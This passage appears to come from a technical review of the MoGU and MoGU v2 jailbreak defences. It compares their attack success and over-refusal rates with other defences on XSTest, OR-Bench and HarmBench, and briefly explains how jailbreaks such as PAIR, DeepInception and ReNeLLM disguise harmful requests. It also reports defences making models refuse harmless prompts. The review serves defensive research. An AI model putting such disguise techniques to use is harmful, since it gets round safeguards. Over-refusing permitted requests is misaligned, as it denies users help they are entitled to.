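Most of the 800 Just-Eval questions are easy to recognise as harmless. Du and colleagues do not include a harder test using requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill a process", which means stopping a program on a computer.

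XSTest is a widely used set of such prompts. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. OR-Bench is a larger alternative. Cui, Chiang and colleagues point out in *OR-Bench* that prompts that provoke needless refusals are hard to write, and they developed a way to generate them automatically.

Recent work shows that tests using ordinary prompts can miss over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two defences, self-reminders and RPO, which adds optimised text to each prompt. With either defence, the refusal rate was below 1 per cent on ordinary reasoning, maths and coding questions. On XSTest, however, self-reminders raised the refusal rate by 8 percentage points over the undefended model, and RPO by 16. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest than on prompts from Open Assistant,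 a collection of ordinary conversations.

The effect depends on the model as well as the defence. In *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), SafeDecoding raised Vicuna's error rate on XSTest from 14.0 to 25.0 per cent but slightly lowered Llama 3's. These error rates cover both safe and unsafe prompts, so they don't measure over-refusal alone.

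*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a defence, built around recognising attacks, that refused up to 9.6 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. It attributes the extra refusals to a classifier that mistook phrases such as "execute a plan" for attacks.

MoGU is likely to have this problem because its routers learned only from everyday requests and blatantly harmful ones. A router could get all of these right by reacting to alarming words, but it would then refuse harmless requests that contain them.

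### Independent tests

*Reactivating Alignment* tests this directly on Vicuna and Llama 2. It used 2,000 ordinary harmless prompts and 2,000 from OR-Bench, and GPT-4 decided which answers were refusals. To test safety, it used seven kinds of jailbreak with 300 cases each, based on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the purpose judged those answers, which avoids the problems of a phrase list.

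The jailbreak columns below show simple averages, calculated for this report, of the seven published success rates. IBProtector is a defence that uses a small model to filter harmful parts out of the prompt. SENTINEL is the study's own method.

| Model and defence | Jailbreak success | Ordinary prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 54.4% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna, MoGU | 9.7% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
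| Vicuna, RPO | 10.9% | 4.3% | 32.4% |
| Vicuna, IBProtector | 12.6% | 33.1% | 68.8% |
| Vicuna, SENTINEL | 4.4% | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Llama 2, none | 22.4% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2, MoGU | 4.1% | 9.5% | 62.5% |
| Llama 2, RPO | 4.2% | 2.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 2, IBProtector | 2.5% | 33.5% | 87.8% |
| Llama 2, SENTINEL | 2.4% | 3.1% | 34.0% |

The safety results broadly support Du and colleagues' findings. MoGU greatly reduced jailbreak success on both models, with requests and attacks that the original paper hadn't used. It again did worst against AutoDAN, which succeeded 30 per cent of the time on Vicuna, compared with 8 per cent in the original paper. The original harmfulness scores, though, were already a sign that the figure might be higher.

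The refusal results are much worse for MoGU. On OR-Bench, it refused about half of the harmless prompts with Vicuna and nearly two-thirds with Llama 2. It also refused noticeably more ordinary prompts with both models. The Vicuna results are further evidence against the printed 2.05 per cent. The Llama 2 results cast doubt on the original finding that refusals hardly changed, although the two studies used different questions and counted refusals differently.

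SENTINEL's lead deserves some caution, because researchers who introduce a defence have an interest in making its competitors look weak. That concern doesn't apply to the comparison between MoGU and RPO, since the study introduced neither. On both models, the average jailbreak success rate was nearly the same against MoGU as against RPO, but MoGU refused about three times as many ordinary prompts on Vicuna and four times as many on Llama 2. In this test, RPO's method of adding a fixed piece of text to every prompt balanced blocking jailbreaks and answering ordinary prompts better than MoGU's routing between two responders.

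*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), which also introduces a competing defence, found larger weaknesses in MoGU's safety. On one of the models it tested, AutoDAN succeeded against MoGU 56 per cent of the time. DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, succeeded 66 per cent of the time. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside another task, succeeded every time, with an average harmfulness score of 3.70. Neither DeepInception nor ReNeLLM was among the original five jailbreaks, so MoGU's protection seems to vary widely between unfamiliar attacks.

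## MoGU v2: fewer routers, trained together with the model

In September 2025, Du and colleagues published MoGU v2, a revised design to fix two faults in the original. The original had a router in every layer, which made it larger than necessary, and it performed poorly on some models, especially ones that reason before they answer. The new paper still seems to be a preprint, since the first author's dblp page, *Yanrui Du*, listed no journal version in February 2026.

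MoGU v2 keeps the two responders, the training losses and the five-token limit. It changes which layers have routers and which parts of the model train alongside the routers.

### Routers only in the later layers

To find out which layers need routers, Du and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer. Each probe is a simple classifier that predicts whether an instruction is harmful from the hidden state of the instruction's last token. They used 200 pairs of harmless and harmful instructions, keeping 100 of the pairs for testing. Across nine models, test accuracy rose with depth and stayed high throughout the later half of the layers. MoGU v2 therefore puts routers only in the later half, which is 16 of the 32 layers in Llama 2.

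Zhou and colleagues had found that the distinction was already clear within a few layers. The results may differ because of the prompts. If the two instructions in each of Du's pairs are similar, a classifier can't separate them just by recognising the style of their source, and early layers may not yet represent the finer distinction.

The probe is only indirect evidence about routers, because its input is each layer's hidden state, while a router's input is the vector that enters the output projection. A more direct test was to put routers in one half of the model or the other. The table gives the average attack success rate over the same seven sets of harmful prompts.

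| Design | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MoGU, all layers | 0.43% | 2.36% | 10.70% | 17.65% | 5.21% |
| Early half only | 1.42% | 12.69% | 50.14% | 31.98% | 9.02% |
| Later half only | 0.78% | 5.14% | 9.10% | 23.68% | 8.06% |
| Full MoGU v2 | 0.64% | 2.79% | 6.56% | 8.29% | 2.21% |

Routers worked better in the later layers on all five models, though only slightly on Llama 2 and Qwen2. The "later half only" figures are identical to those for v2 without its second change, so they show the effect of removing MoGU's early routers and changing nothing else. Without those routers, attacks succeeded more often than against the original MoGU on every model except Falcon, a comparison Du and colleagues don't make. The second change has to make up for that loss before it can improve on the original.

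### Training the query and key maps

In the original MoGU, the base model stays frozen while the routers train. A router can only use the information that reaches it, even if that information doesn't separate harmful requests well from harmless ones.

MoGU v2 adds LoRA matrices to the query and key maps and trains them together with the routers. These maps come before the output projection in each attention block, so training them can change what the router reads, for example by making the last token attend more to words that reveal a harmful purpose. Du and colleagues call this "bidirectional adaptation".

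The new matrices could also directly make refusals more likely. None of the ablations trains them alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better routing rather than ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can't easily explain all of the gain, because supervised fine-tuning on the same data still left Vicuna with a 26.05 per cent attack success rate.

### Counting the parameters

For Llama 2, with vectors of 4,096 numbers, routers 512 wide and LoRA vectors of 8, the published formulas give these totals, in millions of added parameters:

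| Part | Original MoGU | MoGU v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Routers | 268.70 | 134.35 |
| Glad and Unwilling responders | 4.19 | 2.10 |
| Query and key LoRA | none | 4.19 |
| Total | 272.89 | 140.64 |

The routers need 2 × (2 × 4,096 × 512 + 4,096) parameters, or about 8.4 million, in each layer that has them. Using 16 layers instead of 32 halves the number of parameters in both the routers and the responders. The query and key matrices add 4 × 4,096 × 8 parameters per layer, which the formula counts in all 32 layers, so the overall total falls by 48 per cent.

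This saving depends on storing the routers in their oversized form. If they collapse to a single column of numbers each, as the printed formula allows, the original needs about 4.5 million parameters and v2 about 6.4 million. The new version would then be the larger one, because the query and key matrices cost more than the missing routers and responders save. (These collapsed totals are calculated here from the formulas.)

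Du and colleagues report that training takes less than 30 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. For models of about 3 billion parameters or fewer, they narrow the routers to a width of 128, and v2 adds at most 30 million parameters.

### Safety and refusals together

The table compares the base model, the original MoGU and v2 on the seven sets of harmful prompts and the 800 harmless questions. The last four models are small enough to run on phones or in cars.

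| Model | Attacks, base | Attacks, MoGU | Attacks, v2 | Refusals, base | Refusals, MoGU | Refusals, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.21% | 0.43% | 0.64% | 17.88% | 21.38% | 14.00% |
| Vicuna 7B | 38.29% | 2.36% | 2.79% | 5.75% | 22.88% | 6.75% |
| Falcon 7B | 61.77% | 10.70% | 6.56% | 4.50% | 5.50% | 3.00% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10.77% | 5.21% | 2.21% | 6.13% | 31.00% | 10.50% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.08% | 17.65% | 8.29% | 3.50% | 2.75% | 4.25% |
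| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.70% | 36.98% | 13.79% | 14.38% | 9.75% | 8.25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.35% | 10.00% | 8.43% | 13.13% | 17.88% | 7.38% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.28% | 13.93% | 5.78% | 4.88% | 17.50% | 11.75% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13.12% | 4.71% | 1.71% | 3.38% | 14.75% | 13.63% |

MoGU v2 improves most on Vicuna and Qwen2, where the original MoGU caused a lot of over-refusal. Vicuna refused 46 of the 800 harmless questions with no defence, 183 with MoGU and 54 with v2, and v2 kept nearly all of MoGU's protection. Qwen2, an open model from Alibaba, refused 49 with no defence, 248 with MoGU and 84 with v2, and attacks on it succeeded less than half as often with v2 as with MoGU. Llama 2 and Falcon refused fewer harmless questions with v2 than with no defence.

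These questions are mostly easy, so they are weak evidence of how v2 would handle harmless requests that sound dangerous. Independent tests found the original MoGU weakest on such requests.

PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the jailbreak, remains a serious problem. On Mistral it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with no defence, 52 per cent with MoGU and 46 per cent with v2. The other six sets of prompts each succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time against v2 on Mistral. PAIR also succeeded 64 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5 0.5B, and on the 1.5B version it succeeded slightly more often with v2 (50 per cent) than with no defence (46 per cent).

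A likely reason is that PAIR's prompts read like ordinary professional requests. In the printed example, a cybersecurity expert has to perform a "security assessment" of a government database. Nothing in the routers' training data resembles this, so they may not detect the harmful purpose of such prompts.

Results on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, again show how much MoGU depends on the style of its training requests. The plainly worded harmful requests from Just-Eval succeeded 5 per cent of the time with no defence, 62.5 per cent with MoGU and 12.5 per cent with v2. On AdvBench, the source of the harmful training requests, v2 reduced the success rate to zero.

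### Extra refusals on the 3B models

Du and colleagues write that v2 maintains the usability of Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. The usability scores support this, changing from 4.68 to 4.67 for Qwen and from 4.74 to 4.76 for Phi. But Qwen's refusal rate more than doubled and Phi's quadrupled, which suggests the models became less usable.

The two measures probably differ because the refusal rate counts phrases. Phi's refusal rate rose by about 10 percentage points, but its average helpfulness rating fell only from 4.90 to 4.86. If the extra refusals had all been flat refusals rated 1 out of 5, the average would have dropped by about 0.4 (a rough calculation from the published figures). Many of these answers were probably still useful, perhaps because they opened with an apology and then answered the question. That would annoy users, but it would be a much smaller problem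 than a real refusal.

### Exceptions to the claimed improvement

Du and colleagues claim that v2 "consistently outperforms" the original. That's true of most of their results but not all of them.

On Llama 2, the attack success rate rose from 0.43 to 0.64 per cent, which is two more answers out of about 770 and could easily be chance. On Vicuna it rose from 2.36 to 2.79 per cent, or five more answers, but the average harmfulness score fell from 1.18 to 1.11. For AutoDAN prompts, the average score fell from 1.76 with the original to 1.00 with v2. Since the harmfulness score is usually the better guide, v2 is probably at least as safe on Vicuna.

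Mistral is the clearest exception. MoGU v2 halved the attack success rate, but it refused more harmless questions than the original MoGU and scored slightly lower on usability (4.48 against 4.52, with the base model at 4.64). Most of the drop from the base model came from the depth rating, which fell from 4.45 to 3.97, so the main drawback on Mistral seems to be shallower answers.

### Which changes matter

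Du and colleagues also removed three components of v2 in turn and measured the attack success rate:

| Version | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MoGU v2 | 0.64% | 2.79% | 6.56% | 8.29% | 2.21% |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.49% | 5.00% | 16.74% | 7.71% | 4.14% |
| Without the L1 term | 1.21% | 21.78% | 13.05% | 9.43% | 4.91% |
| Without query and key training | 0.78% | 5.14% | 9.10% | 23.68% | 8.06% |

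Their discussion doesn't match these numbers. They write that the ratio loss mattered most on Vicuna and the L1 term on Falcon, but the table shows the reverse. The original MoGU ablation matches the table on Vicuna. They also write that removing any component made the models less safe, but in the table Llama 2 and Mistral became slightly safer without the ratio loss.

Query and key training clearly helps Mistral and Qwen2. But none of these tests covers refusals of harmless questions, so they don't show what caused v2's most important gain, the drop in those refusals on Vicuna and Qwen2.

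The router weights partly explain v2's improvement. On average, v2's routers gave more weight than the original's to the Glad responder on harmless questions and to the Unwilling responder on jailbreaks. Some of this difference could come from the averaging, because v2's average leaves out the early layers, where the weights are probably more evenly split. To the extent that the difference is real, v2 improves by favoring one responder more strongly, which makes it more like a yes-or-no classifier.

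### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering. Du and colleagues tested two from DeepSeek's R1 series, both built on Qwen models. Because MoGU controls only the first five tokens, on these models it controls the start of the reasoning instead of the answer.

Du and colleagues therefore needed a new form of training refusal, and tried two. In "refusal-think", the refusal appears in the working itself. In "zero-think", the working is empty and the model refuses immediately. On the 7-billion-parameter model, attacks against the original MoGU succeeded 16.64 per cent of the time with refusal-think and 50.73 per cent with zero-think, which is worse than no defence. With v2, the rates were 5.00 and 5.75 per cent.

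Zero-think may do badly because the markers around the empty reasoning use up several of the five tokens. The base model could then take over before the refusal has properly begun, without the reasoning that might have revealed the harm. This would explain the original's result, but not why v2 mostly avoids the problem on the larger model.

With refusal-think, the results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

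| Version | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.99% | 90.4% |
| Original MoGU | 16.64% | 78.6% |
| MoGU v2 | 5.00% | 89.6% |

The accuracy column covers 500 school-level word problems from GSM8K. The model solved 59 fewer of them with the original MoGU, but only 4 fewer with v2. Its general usability score fell just from 4.41 to 4.39 with either version, so a defence can apparently damage a model's reasoning without making its everyday answers look much worse.

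### Repairing fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model for a particular job can weaken its safety training even when the job is harmless. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on reasoning problems, its accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 41.6 to 66.0 per cent, but attack success rose from 6.12 to 60.73 per cent. They then applied v2 to the fine-tuned model. Attack success fell to 7.27 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 65.2 per cent. (These attack figures come from a slightly different set of prompts, without GCG, because fine-tuned models answered GCG prompts incoherently.)

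The alternatives tested did much worse on safety than v2. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the fine-tuning data kept accuracy at 66.8 per cent but left attack success at 35.27 per cent. Three methods that adjust the model's weights after fine-tuning left attack success between 42 and 49 per cent. With v2, the fine-tuned Qwen2 model had an attack success rate of 6.06 per cent, down from 19.06 per cent before fine-tuning.

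To preserve accuracy, half of the harmless training instructions have to come from the new task. MoGU writes the opening of every answer, including answers to reasoning problems. If it was trained only on everyday requests, it may begin in the wrong format, and the fine-tuned model has to continue from there. Without the task examples, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on Llama 2 and by 4 or 5 points on Qwen2, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the mixed version is used. However, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded more often with the mixture than without it, when the rate was only 3.56 per cent.

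Much the same group took a different approach in a companion paper, *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025). They constrain the model during fine-tuning to prevent its tendency to refuse harmful requests from drifting.

### Other ways to switch behaviour within one model

Other researchers have also built models that can change their behaviour without switching to a second model. They used different models and tests, so their scores can't be ranked against MoGU's.

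*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, 2026) has the aim closest to MoGU's. It adds a vector to the model's hidden states and trains it to be nearly zero for harmless requests and to push towards refusal for harmful ones. A harmless request should therefore get almost the same answer as the base model would give, whereas MoGU sends it mainly through the Glad responder.

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) leave the choice to the operator. They trained Qwen3-8B to give three kinds of answer to the same request: a safe and helpful one, an unfiltered one and a refusal. The operator selects among them with a secret random string in the system prompt, which holds the operator's hidden instructions to the model. Across five English test sets, the model gave safe, constructive answers 95.8 per cent of the time in the helpful setting and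 refused 88.6 per cent of the time in the refusing setting.

The helpful setting is meant to handle harmful requests without a router. But if the operator wants the model to refuse only some requests outright, a separate filter has to identify them, which brings back the cut-off problem that MoGU was meant to solve. The unfiltered setting, intended for internal safety testing, is also easier to misuse than the Glad responder, because someone who learned the string and could put it in the system prompt wouldn't need access to the model's weights. A wrong string doesn't unlock the setting, but in a version trained on both English and Chinese data, random strings lowered the English safety score from 97.45 to 90.83 out of 100.

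*Mixture of insighTful Experts (MoTE)* (Liu, Gou and colleagues, 2025) also attaches several sets of LoRA matrices to one model, but divides the work by stage. One expert analyses the question, another plans a safe response and a third writes the answer, with a shared expert active throughout. Special tokens mark where each stage begins, so the model doesn't need a router to detect harmful requests. MoTE also doesn't train any expert to comply with everything or refuse everything.

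Liu and colleagues tested their method on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 92 per cent of them, and OpenAI's o1 answered 93 per cent. The Llama version's responses are longer because it writes an analysis and a plan before the answer, but letting it skip stages on easy questions kept most of the benefit with less than half the output.
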